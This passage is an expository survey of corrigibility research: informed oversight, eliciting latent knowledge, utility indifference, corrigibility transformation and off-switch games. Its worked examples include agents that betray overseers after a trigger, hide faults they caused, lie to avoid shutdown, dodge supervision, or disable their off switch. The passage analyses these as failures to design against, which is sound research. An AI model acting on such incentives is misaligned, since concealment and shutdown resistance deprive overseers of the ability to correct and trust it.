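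The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger found a gap in this approach. A training process might search for ways to betray the overseer and store only the results in the trained system, much as a printed table stores answers without the working. It makes little sense to say that a table has beliefs, so the system would pass as honest. Hubinger concluded that the whole training process has to be honest, not just the agent it produces. An agent might also behave well until it sees a certain sign, such as news that somebody has factored a particular enormous number, and then turn on its overseer. It need not know this about itself now, so even if it is transparent about its present plans and B knows everything it knows, B could still miss the danger.

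An overseer like this would also take a lot of computation to run. Christiano accepts that, provided B rates only some of A's actions. If B needs ten times as much computation as A, B should rate fewer than one action in ten.

### An agent that shows its work

B might instead look at A's thoughts as well as its actions. A record of A opening an old book and copying out a story would expose the plagiarism. jessicat noted that this requires B to understand something about A's mental architecture, whereas a more generic solution would make only weak assumptions about it. Language models that reason in ordinary words make B's task easier, as long as those words match their actual reasoning.

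Christiano objects that B can observe everything A observes and still not understand what A understands. In the security example, B might watch every bit that crosses an interface and learn almost nothing. A harmless-looking sequence could cause a lot of trouble, and even a mundane gap in B's understanding could hide an attack just as effectively as a complete lack of access.

Dai raised a case in which A's thoughts contain nothing suspicious. A is thinking about some unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in B's evaluation method. A thinks this way because it earned high ratings in training. An inspector who searches A's mind for hostile intentions won't find any, because the training process found the flaw without A ever looking for it.

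Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. He suggested that the overseer could inspect the successive versions of the system that training produces, find the last one for which oversight still works, and retrain from just before the flaw appeared. This depends on training changing the system slowly and continuously, so that a strengthened copy of an earlier version can always oversee the current one. Dai was less sure that training would be so gradual, since people sometimes improve things in leaps and an algorithm might too. When Dai asked what looking for attacks would involve, Hubinger called it "the hard part" and a very open question.

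Hubinger normally imagines oversight as part of the loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce, so that the system lowers its loss by making itself transparent to the overseer. Transparency is then an added behaviour, and the system could also lower its loss by merely appearing transparent. He considered making oversight a constraint that the system has to satisfy, which might be harder to game, but decided against it. He expects transparency to be so difficult that training will need a strong, continuous push towards it, and he doubts that a constraint would prevent much gaming.

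### An explanation with each action

In a milder version of this remedy, A sends an explanation with each action. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes a form that Christiano suggested, in which A chooses an action and an explanation to maximise the sum of B's evaluation and a measure of how informative the explanation is. This is meant to lead A to take good actions and report whatever is relevant to B's evaluation. But a good explanation sometimes lowers the evaluation, which gives A a reason to withhold it.

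In the artwork example, suppose a fully informative explanation adds 0.2 to A's reward. A's own story with an honest explanation earns 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and a copied story with an honest explanation earns 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. A copied story with no explanation earns 0.9, so A copies a story and doesn't explain it.

Raising the bonus to 0.5 would give the honest original 1.1, while the unexplained copy would still earn 0.9, but this helps only if someone can measure how informative an explanation is. If B does the measuring, A can attach several pages on the plot and the style and leave out the source. B doesn't know that anything is missing and may well award the full bonus, which brings the copy to 1.4. The larger bonus has then made things worse, and B would need the knowledge that the explanation was supposed to supply in order to measure it properly.

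Christiano also told Dai that B sometimes needs a hint about what is wrong with an action, and A has no reason to give one. A second system could earn rewards by pointing out A's faults, an arrangement known as debate, but no one has yet shown that debate works. He added that some of what A knows comes from complicated regularities in its training data, which a hint may not convey.

Another participant described an agent that searches all possible plans for one that serves its own malicious goal but looks good to B when given a normal explanation. Dai thought continued training should remove such an agent, because a similar agent that cared more about pleasing B would earn higher ratings. The reply was that this is true in theory, but reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that training finds the best possible agent. Even if it did, that agent would care only about looking good to B, and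 such an agent copies artworks. Dai expected that too much optimisation for looking good would reliably trigger faults in B's evaluation.

### Low ratings for whatever the overseer cannot understand

Dai first suggested a simpler approach, in which B can give an action a low rating if B can't see why it is good. This limits A's performance to B's level, but Dai thought that was acceptable because people could later amplify the agent into a more capable overseer by combining many copies of it or giving it more time.

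Dai's rule would be good for corrigibility if B could apply it. A would earn the most reward by proposing actions that B can follow and supplying whatever B needs to follow them, so A would have a reason to be informative without a separate bonus for it.

Christiano objected that the rule would make A uncompetitive. He wants a safe agent to be able to do any task that AI can do, without costing much more than unsafe methods, and some useful actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Under Dai's rule, A can never take them. Amplification might eventually enable B to understand one of these actions, but by then a more capable A would know of others that B couldn't understand, so B would never catch up. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and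 supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and end up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" that their AI could do.

Dai asked why B couldn't just observe that such actions tend to have good results and rate them accordingly. Christiano replied that if B accepts "well it worked, didn't it?" as an argument, A may again know something that B doesn't, such as why the action was bad even though it looked good. The user who rewards his AI when he sees no sign of an attack accepts the same argument.

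Christiano also found it unclear what accepting only understood actions would mean. B understands only some of an action's many consequences, and cannot rule out those it has never thought of. Dai suggested that B might ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the idea itself. B would sometimes approve of something with bad side effects, but it would make the same mistakes when acting alone. Christiano thought the two cases differed because people who work out a sophisticated action for themselves usually understand why it works, unless they find it by luck or by a very powerful search. He considers very powerful searches dangerous for the same reason that A is.

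Dai noticed that this distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Christiano had also said that overseers sometimes approve of an action because similar actions turned out well in the past, and that this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out. An overseer who reasons this way does not understand why the action works, even when deciding alone. Christiano accepted that the danger therefore extends to approval-directed agents whose overseers never rate with hindsight. Hugh's long deliberation does not protect him if he ends it by trusting a track record that Arthur knows is misleading.

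The overseer, B, gives up useful actions if it insists on reasons for them, but judging A by results gives A an incentive to fake those results. Christiano wants to avoid this choice by giving B access to what A knows, so he treats informed oversight as a necessary part of his wider plan.

### The vault and its two reporters

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, examined how people might get at such knowledge. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* sets the problem in a vault that holds a diamond. An AI runs the vault's machinery, and people watch through cameras. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. The AI can then choose actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

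Some sequences of actions interfere with the cameras, so that the video shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor may have to represent both the theft and the interference. In that sense it "knows" about them, but the knowledge is latent, meaning it is somewhere in the predictor's internal state but not in the predicted video. The predictor could leave people uninformed without trying to hide anything or improve its ratings, because its only output is video.

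The natural remedy is to train a reporter, an additional component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People look at simple situations they understand, answer questions such as whether the diamond is safe, and train the reporter to give the same answers. At least two different kinds of reporter would learn to give these answers. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what the video will show and then answers as a person who watched that video would.

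| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, cameras working | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond visibly gone, cameras working | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, false picture on the cameras | Gone | Safe |

If the training questions cover only the situations in the top two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly, so training doesn't favor the direct translator. People would find out which reporter they had only in the situation in the last row, where they can't check the answer.

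Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because training then favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and a false picture fools them in ten. The human simulator makes the same ten mistakes, so it matches all 1,000 answers, while the direct translator matches 990. People can remove some of these errors by installing more cameras and labelling only the cases they are sure about. But a simulator of a person with more cameras will still match every label, and it will fail in the first situation where all the cameras show a false picture.

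ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside ideas, frames this in terms of Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different things depend on one another. The predictor and the human have different nets, but both reflect the same reality, so there should be some way to translate between them. A search for any mapping may instead find one that translates only the observations, in this case the video, and infers everything else as a human would. The call also describes a gap between what gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, can build into a predictor and what people could work out by scientific inquiry with similar computing resources. Where that gap exists, people can't check the translation by working out for themselves what the predictor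 knows.

One idea was to train reporters by rewarding answers that are harder to predict, or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state, because a human simulator's answers vary less than a direct translator's. Suppose the video shows the diamond in all of 100 predicted futures, but a thief has taken it in ten of them. A human simulator answers "safe" all 100 times because the video always looks the same to a person, while a direct translator answers "gone" in the ten futures with a theft.

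ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds a person would consider consistent with the video. If a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at one in ten, this reporter also answers "gone" in about ten of the 100 futures. Its answers vary as much as the direct translator's and change when the predictor's state changes, but they are unrelated to the thefts. On average it flags one of the ten real thefts and raises nine false alarms. ARC adds that where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this strategy is too, so a preference for simple or fast reporters won't remove it.

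The counterexample shows that rewarding variable answers doesn't guarantee a truthful reporter, though not that training would produce the random reporter. ARC was looking for methods that work in the worst case, so a single plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. An idea that fails this test might still help with particular systems.

### Ratings for the failed backup

Suppose an overseer rates the agent in the file-clearing example after it has finished. The backup may have failed by itself, or the agent may have caused the failure while clearing the disk. One overseer sees only the cleared disk and any message from the agent, and another knows everything the agent knows. Their ratings might look like this:

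| What happened | What the agent does | Sees the disk and any message | Knows what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup failed by itself | Says nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The backup failed by itself | Reports it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The agent caused the failure | Says nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The agent caused the failure | Reports it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two overseers give the same rating whenever the agent reports the failure, because they then know the same things. With the less informed overseer, the agent reports a failure it had no part in, because the overseer welcomes the news and gives a rating of 0.9 instead of 0.8, but it conceals a failure it caused, because reporting it would lower the rating from 0.8 to 0.5. Ordinary ratings can therefore encourage the agent to report a lot while still discouraging reports of its own errors and side effects, which the overseer most needs.

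With the better informed overseer, the agent reports both failures without a separate reward for doing so. Informing the overseer is then derived from the agent's other incentives, provided that informed oversight has been solved. That condition is demanding, and whether it covers the backup depends on what counts as an action. Christiano defines informed oversight as being able to figure out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. If the only action under review is deleting the folder, the backup is irrelevant and the overseer needn't hear about it. The backup becomes relevant only if the overseer also evaluates the agent's decision to finish the job without saying anything.

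A reporter of the kind ARC wants would help in a different way. It answers questions, so the overseer would have to ask whether anything had gone wrong that they would want to know about. A direct translator would mention the backup, whereas a human simulator would say everything was fine if the overseer's screen still showed a green light for the backup. The direct translator would thus provide transparency on request. An overseer who asked before every rating could use the answer to lower the agent's rating when it had stayed silent about a problem, which would give the agent a reason to inform the overseer.

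Neither reporter would make the agent ask about the folder. The overseer knows whether they still need it, but the agent doesn't. A better view of the agent's knowledge can reveal the agent's one-in-ten doubt but cannot resolve it.

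## Utility indifference

An approval-directed agent reports a fault when it expects its overseer to approve of the report. Utility indifference is a more limited technique that leaves the agent with an ordinary goal of its own and changes only what the agent stands to gain or lose from being switched off. Stuart Armstrong devised it, and Soares and colleagues examined a version in 2015 as a possible solution to what they call the shutdown problem.

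### The shutdown problem

The agent in their model acts twice. It takes a first action, *a*₁, then observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action, *a*₂. The programmers have written one utility function, N, for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, that rewards the agent for shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single utility function, U, so that the agent:

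- shuts down if they press the button;
- has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it;
- has no incentive to press it itself or to get them to press it;
- builds other agents only if those obey the button too;
- otherwise maximises N.

The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose the agent in the file-clearing example expects the rest of its work to be worth 8 and a shutdown 0. With a 0.1 chance of a press, it expects 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A lie that takes effort worth 0.5 and rules out the press would bring 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the agent lies. If the programmers raise the value of a shutdown to 20, the agent wants them to press the button. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't reach its button might then do harm to make people press it.

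### The correction term

Utility indifference adds a correction, *f*, to the shutdown case:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + *f*(*a*₁), if somebody does

*f*(*a*₁) = E[N | no press, *a*₁] − E[S | press, *a*₁]

The first part of *f* is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected to achieve without a press. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from S. If the remaining work is worth 8 and a shutdown is worth 0, the correction is 8, and the agent expects 8 with or without a press. If a shutdown is worth 20, the correction is −12, and the agent again expects 8 in both cases. Since *f* depends only on the first action, it doesn't affect the second. After a press, the agent therefore maximizes S by shutting down.

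The expected utility of the first action is now E[N | no press, *a*₁]. The probability of a press no longer appears in this expression, so the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

### Why the agent stays silent

The agent has noticed the failed backup and can report it before continuing. Suppose reporting reduces the value of the remaining work by 1, to 7. Suppose it also raises the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9, because people will want to stop everything and look at the disk. The table also includes the lie from the earlier calculation.

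| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility without *f* | Expected utility with *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.1 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Report the fault | 0.9 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Tell a lie that rules out a press | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Without the correction, the agent loses 6.5 by reporting, mostly because it will probably have to shut down. The correction removes that part of the loss and leaves only the loss from making the report. N doesn't reward the agent for reporting, so it keeps quiet, and it would do so even if the remaining loss were only 0.01. If that loss were zero, the agent would be indifferent, and the overseer would hear about the backup only if the agent happened to break the tie in favor of reporting.

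Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent will not give up even a little utility to change the probability of a press. This is the main merit of the construction. The correction makes silence better than the lie, which would otherwise be the best choice, so the agent no longer has a motive to deceive people about the button when that takes effort. The correction does not remove other motives for deception. The agent might achieve more by N if the overseer wrongly believed that another folder was disposable. A lie can also be less work than the truth, so if somebody asks about the backup, the agent types "all fine" when that is quicker than describing the fault.

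The agent treats a broken button in the same way. Repairing it reduces utility by 1 and only makes a press possible, so the agent expects a utility of 7 if it repairs the button and 8 if it doesn't. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists an AI that wants to preserve its switch among the aims of this research, but the 2015 construction does not achieve this. Explaining its plans also takes the agent effort, and the explanation would mainly help the overseer decide whether to press the button, a decision that doesn't affect the agent's expected utility.

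Questions are a more complicated case. The agent may still ask about the folder, because the answer affects how well it does by N, but the correction adds nothing to that reason. It has no reason to ask whether N is the right goal. N stays the same whatever people reply, and the most their reply could lead to is a press, to which the agent is indifferent. Even if it learns that they are thinking of pressing the button, it has no reason to find out why. (The off-switch game, a later model, gives a robot such a reason by treating a press as evidence of what the human wants.)

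### Presses that follow bad news

These calculations assume that the chance of a button press doesn't depend on how well things are going according to N. Real overseers are more likely to press the button when something has gone wrong, and this makes the indifferent agent behave worse.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. They call this managing the news, because the agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck.

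The same thing can happen with the folder. Suppose the overseer would notice at once if a needed folder disappeared, and would press the button. If the agent deletes the folder and no press follows, the folder must have been disposable. The agent therefore values immediate deletion at 10 and asking first at 8, so it deletes without asking. It would do so even if only one folder in ten were disposable. An agent maximising N alone would have asked, so the correction is what stops the agent from seeking clarification.

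If the overseer wouldn't notice the loss, the agent would gain from an alarm that told them about it and led them to press the button. But the alarm would only report damage the agent no longer has any reason to avoid. When people tend to press the button after news that is *good* according to N, the incentive is reversed, and Soares and colleagues warn that the agent would then want to change the people. The construction thus removes the motive to deceive people about the button only where presses are unrelated to the agent's success.

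### What the 2015 paper concedes

Soares and colleagues say their construction doesn't solve the shutdown problem. They think managing the news may be fixable by having the agent reason about what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of treating the lack of a press as information about the world.

They are less hopeful about the agents their agent builds. In their example, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery stop when somebody presses the button lowers the agent's utility by 1, and that S assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which the machinery keeps running. The correction cancels this penalty, so an agent that skips the work expects −1,000 + 1,008 = 8 after a press, while one that does the work expects 7. Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but it still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad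 gambles.

It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping itself easy to shut down. If it put this above everything else, it might use up its resources repeatedly checking that the button worked. Even S is hard to write, because an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping at once. Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may require giving up utility maximisation, though they don't know what would replace it.

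They also reject penalties for deception, for blocking the button and for building agents without one, because such penalties give the system a reason to search for loopholes. They object even if the search is bound to fail, because they think programmers who run a system that looks for ways to harm them have already made a mistake. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, where it would compete with the heating coil, instead of building a toaster that doesn't burn the bread.

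Utility indifference follows that advice by removing a motive instead of opposing it. This is a sensible way to prevent deception, since an agent with no motive to deceive mostly won't. But an agent needs some motive to report a fault, and a method that only removes motives cannot provide one.

### Causal indifference and the vigilant human

Jessica Taylor proposed a variant in 2016 that Carey and Everitt call causal indifference. The agent considers two hypothetical cases, one where somebody has set the button from outside to "not pressed" and one where somebody has set it to "pressed". It maximises the sum of its expected N in the first case and its expected S in the second. Its actions don't affect which case occurs.

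This fixes several of the problems above. Skipping the work on the machinery is now worth 8 − 1,000, and doing it is worth 7 + 0, so the agent does the work. The agent also no longer infers anything about the folder from imagining that nobody presses the button. Deleting is worth 5 again and asking is worth 8, so the agent asks. But staying silent about the backup is still worth 8 and reporting it is worth 7, so the agent stays silent. Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

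Carey and Everitt give the human's knowledge a formal role in their analysis. They call a human *vigilant* if they request a shutdown whenever stopping the agent has a higher expected utility than letting it continue, given the information the human has and how the agent actually behaves. Somebody who always requests a shutdown is vigilant without knowing anything, but a better informed person can be vigilant with fewer requests. Carey and Everitt prove that both kinds of indifference lead to appropriate shutdown under certain conditions, including that the indifferent agent keeps the human vigilant. The proof therefore assumes that the human receives whatever information vigilance requires.

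They also describe an algorithm that makes vigilance a constraint. The agent may maximise its reward only with policies that are certain to keep the human vigilant, that obey a request to shut down, and that allow a shutdown without harm. Such an agent can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. But, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, vigilance depends on the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could simply have the agent maximise it. The constraint also concerns only the decision to shut down, so it wouldn't require the agent to report a failed backup that gives no reason to stop it, even though an overseer might well want to know.

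### An agent that can refuse updates for free

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach, which is meant to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one without making the agent less effective. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, at no cost. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a less formal account of the same work, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Hudson then gives the agent a new reward for each action *a*:

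R(*a*, refuse updates) = Q(*a*, refuse updates)

R(*a*, accept updates) = Q(*a*, refuse updates) + δ

Q(*a*, refuse updates) is the total reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action *a* now and refuses any update that arrives. The bonus δ is positive. The agent considers only the immediate reward R, but Q already includes the long-term effects of its action.

If the agent paid to unplug its switch, Q would fall by the amount it paid, with no gain in return, since the agent could have refused the shutdown for free. It accepts the shutdown because accepting earns δ more than refusing. It gets this bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it has no motive to provoke one. The method also avoids the folder problem. An agent that refuses a shutdown still faces the consequences of having deleted something the overseer needed, so Q counts that outcome in full, and asking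 is again worth more than deleting at once.

Under the backup with δ = 1, however, keeping quiet and accepting updates is worth 8 + 1 = 9, while reporting the fault and accepting updates is worth 7 + 1 = 8. The agent therefore keeps quiet and lets anyone shut it down. A report would raise the chance of a press to 0.9, but this makes no difference because Q is calculated as if the agent refuses.

Hudson's definition of corrigibility leads to the same result. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates through the proper channels were guaranteed to have no effect. An agent that reported faults only so that people could correct it would fail this test, because it would stop reporting if corrections didn't work. Hudson says the method covers only obedience to a shutdown request, and the original goal would have to ensure that people are kept informed.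 The less formal account leaves incentives to permit supervision for a separate post. According to the same account, a corrigible AI whose goal is making paperclips would stop partway through an attempted takeover if someone said "please stop". That person would first have to notice the takeover, and the transformed goal gives the AI no reason to mention it.

Hudson admits in a footnote that the method doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when doing so takes no effort or resources, and recommends making the update channels hard to disrupt. This may work for switches and cables, but an agent can also prevent an update by not mentioning the fault that would have prompted it, which usually takes less effort than reporting it.

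### The gridworld tests

Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a goal had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one shutdown was a proper command, and the agent could disable either tile. When the proper tile was active, agents with the transformed reward accepted its shutdown in 89% or 92% of 64 training runs, depending on whether the other tile was active too. None of the four alternatives reached 10%.

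The second test is more relevant to transparency. Agents earned rewards for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervision. In the world with the most fruit, they picked an average of 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits and 0.33 supervised ones. Agents with the transformed reward didn't avoid supervised fruit, and they accepted an update in about 98% of tests. A large fixed reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, but less well where it was scarce.

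This is modest evidence that the method can stop agents from hiding what they do. The tests didn't measure whether agents would inform overseers, because the agents had no way to report in either world. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language models that write code, with the new goal given in the prompt. These models accepted shutdown and goal changes while still performing well when no update took effect.

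Hudson lists two main theoretical limits. The first is that the agent must choose its actions by their causal effects. A reader of the informal account objected that language models can choose to follow other decision theories, and Hudson replied that training would probably select against this. The second concerns agents that the first agent creates. Hudson extends the method to them by letting the first agent refuse updates on their behalf and by penalising it for creating agents that aren't corrigible, but nobody has a precise definition of creating an agent.

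Designers could still add a reward for informing overseers to the original goal, as Hudson suggests, and either construction would make this much easier. Suppose this reward is 2 for reporting a fault. Under utility indifference, a report is worth 9 and silence 8, so the agent reports the backup. Hudson's method adds δ to both values and gives the same result. Without either correction, an agent would need a reward of more than 6.5 to make up for the likely shutdown, even if it kept the reward after a press. Some later models include a similar term for truthfulness. The agent could still earn the reward by causing faults itself and reporting them.

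## The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason to find out why somebody wants to press its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that does have a reason, because it tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. If she reaches for the switch, the robot can infer that its plan was probably bad for her, so it benefits from leaving the switch working. The paper models this as a simple assistance game, in which the human and the robot share the human's utility function but only the human knows it at the start.

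### The three moves

The robot is considering one action, *a*, which would bring the human a utility of U. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- take action *a* at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch, which brings U;
- make the move *w*(*a*), which tells the human that it would like to do *a*, and wait for her reply;
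- switch itself off, which brings 0.

If the robot waits, the human either switches it off, which brings 0, or lets it go ahead, which brings U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the move *w*(*a*) "informs" the human of what the robot would like to do, and that if she agrees, the robot does it "as promised". The robot therefore cannot wait without announcing its plan, or announce one plan and carry out another. The human also knows what the action is worth to her, so she never needs an explanation. Informing and transparency about the proposed action are thus assumed in this model, and only the robot's choice to wait is left to be derived.

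Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deliberately kept the game simple, as an abstract model of situations that might include communication and deception. They suggest making the human less certain about the robot's plans as one possible extension.

### The incentive to wait

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

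Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

The two values inside the brackets belong to acting at once and to switching itself off. If Δ is positive, the robot waits.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. In the file-clearing example, the action is deleting the folder, so U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human stops the deletion when it would do harm. Deleting at once is worth 5, so Δ = 9 − 5 = 4.

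This is the same 4 that a free answer was worth when the agent could ask about the folder. The human's decision to allow or stop the deletion tells the robot whether she needs the folder, just as an answer would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Their Theorem 1 states that with a rational human

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)} ≥ 0

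The first quantity in the brackets is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, which is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the folder. The second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once, which is 0.1 × 40 = 4. Δ is the smaller of the two, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. Suppose lightning switched the robot off one time in ten, regardless of what was in the folder. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, less than the 5 from deleting at once. The rational human also switches the robot off one time in ten, but only when deleting the folder would be a mistake, which raises the value of waiting to 9. If the robot treats the human as a random part of its surroundings, waiting can never be worth more than the better of its other two moves.

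### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, whichever kind of folder it is. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.1 × 40 × *q* = 9 − 13*q*

Deleting at once is still worth 5, so the robot stops waiting once *q* passes 4/13, or about 0.31. It would not wait for a human who is right two times out of three, even though it still has its one-in-ten doubt about the folder.

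Needless stops account for 9*q* of the loss, and wrongly allowed deletions for 4*q*. If the human only ever made the second mistake, the value of waiting would be 9 − 4*q*, which never falls below 5, so the robot would never gain by disabling the switch. At worst she would approve everything, and the outcome would be the same as if the robot had not waited. If she made only needless stops, the robot would gain by disabling the switch once she made them more than 44% of the time.

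Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance of permission is π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, she would stop the deletion of a disposable folder about 27% of the time but let the robot delete a needed one only about 2% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 6.5, so the robot would still wait. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

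Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

"The Off-Switch Game" illustrates a negative Δ with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear idea of what it should do, the toddler would be a poor judge of any fault, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Few people would object to that, but the robot applies the same formula to an adult overseer, using its own estimate of her reliability as *q* or β. A robot that wrongly puts a good overseer's error rate at 0.35 will disable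 its switch, and Theorem 1 doesn't protect against such mistaken beliefs.

If the robot could explain what is in the folder, and this lowered the human's error rate from 0.35 to 0.1, the value of waiting would rise from 4.45 to 7.7, well above the 5 from acting at once. Because they share a payoff, the robot would then have a reason to inform her, but the original game doesn't include this move. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a related point about agents that regard human intervention purely as a risk. They can lower that risk through transparency, which leaves overseers better able to judge the agent and gives them less cause to intervene, or by influencing overseers in ways that leave them less well informed. Which is more attractive depends on the downsides of each and how likely it is to work, and Clark doesn't claim to know either.

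### A robot that is already certain

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the probability that the folder is disposable varies while the payoffs stay the same.

| Probability that the folder is disposable | Delete at once | Wait for a rational human | Δ | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |
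| 0.98 | 9 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 0.075 |
| 0.999 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that is certain of the human's preferences learns nothing from her decision. A rational human would always agree with the robot, so waiting and acting are worth the same. If she ever makes mistakes, waiting is worth less, because the only difference she can make is to stop an action the robot knows is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that waiting is optimal for such a robot only if the human is rational.

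Waiting also carries no penalty in this game. If it took up the human's time, as asking does in the file-clearing example, a nearly certain robot would stop waiting even for a perfectly rational human. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. The robot estimates her utility function from these, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. If messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

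A robot can lack uncertainty because of its design rather than because it has good evidence. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to her. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did. The human in this model does best by stating her preferences honestly, except in individual cases where noise distorts her judgement. The robot sends no messages, so the model doesn't cover its honesty.

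Certainty about the goal doesn't by itself remove the incentive. Clark points out that an agent sure of its goal may still expect overseers to catch mistakes in how it carries the goal out. For example, a robot might be certain which folder is disposable but think there is a 5% chance that its command will delete a needed one instead. Deleting at once is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, while waiting for somebody to check the command is worth 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot which knew the human's utility function exactly could still lack some fact about the world that she knows. Δ depends on uncertainty about the value of the particular action, whatever the source of that uncertainty.

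Designers might try to keep Δ high by making the robot more doubtful than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then produce less value. If a folder is 99.9% likely to be disposable and each check lowers the payoff by 1, an agent averages 8.99 by checking, compared with 9.95 without checking. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

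The incentive also depends on the switch being the robot's only source of information about the human's wishes, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If the robot can learn the same thing elsewhere, it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. Suppose a register lists every folder that people still need. Disabling the switch and reading the register has an expected value of 9, the same as waiting for a rational human. If the human errs one time in ten, waiting is worth only 7.7, so the robot prefers the register. It will probably make the right decision about the folder, but nobody will be able to stop it if the register is out of date.

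In this model, asking good clarifying questions can also give the robot less reason to keep its off switch. Each answer the human gives makes the robot more certain, which lowers the value of letting her intervene later.

### An assistant that knows something the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. Their game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world. The human and an AI assistant each make a private observation, which may reveal only part of that state. The assistant then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human allows or stops the action. Both receive the same payoff. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, meaning the two rules, one for each player, that together give the highest expected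 payoff.

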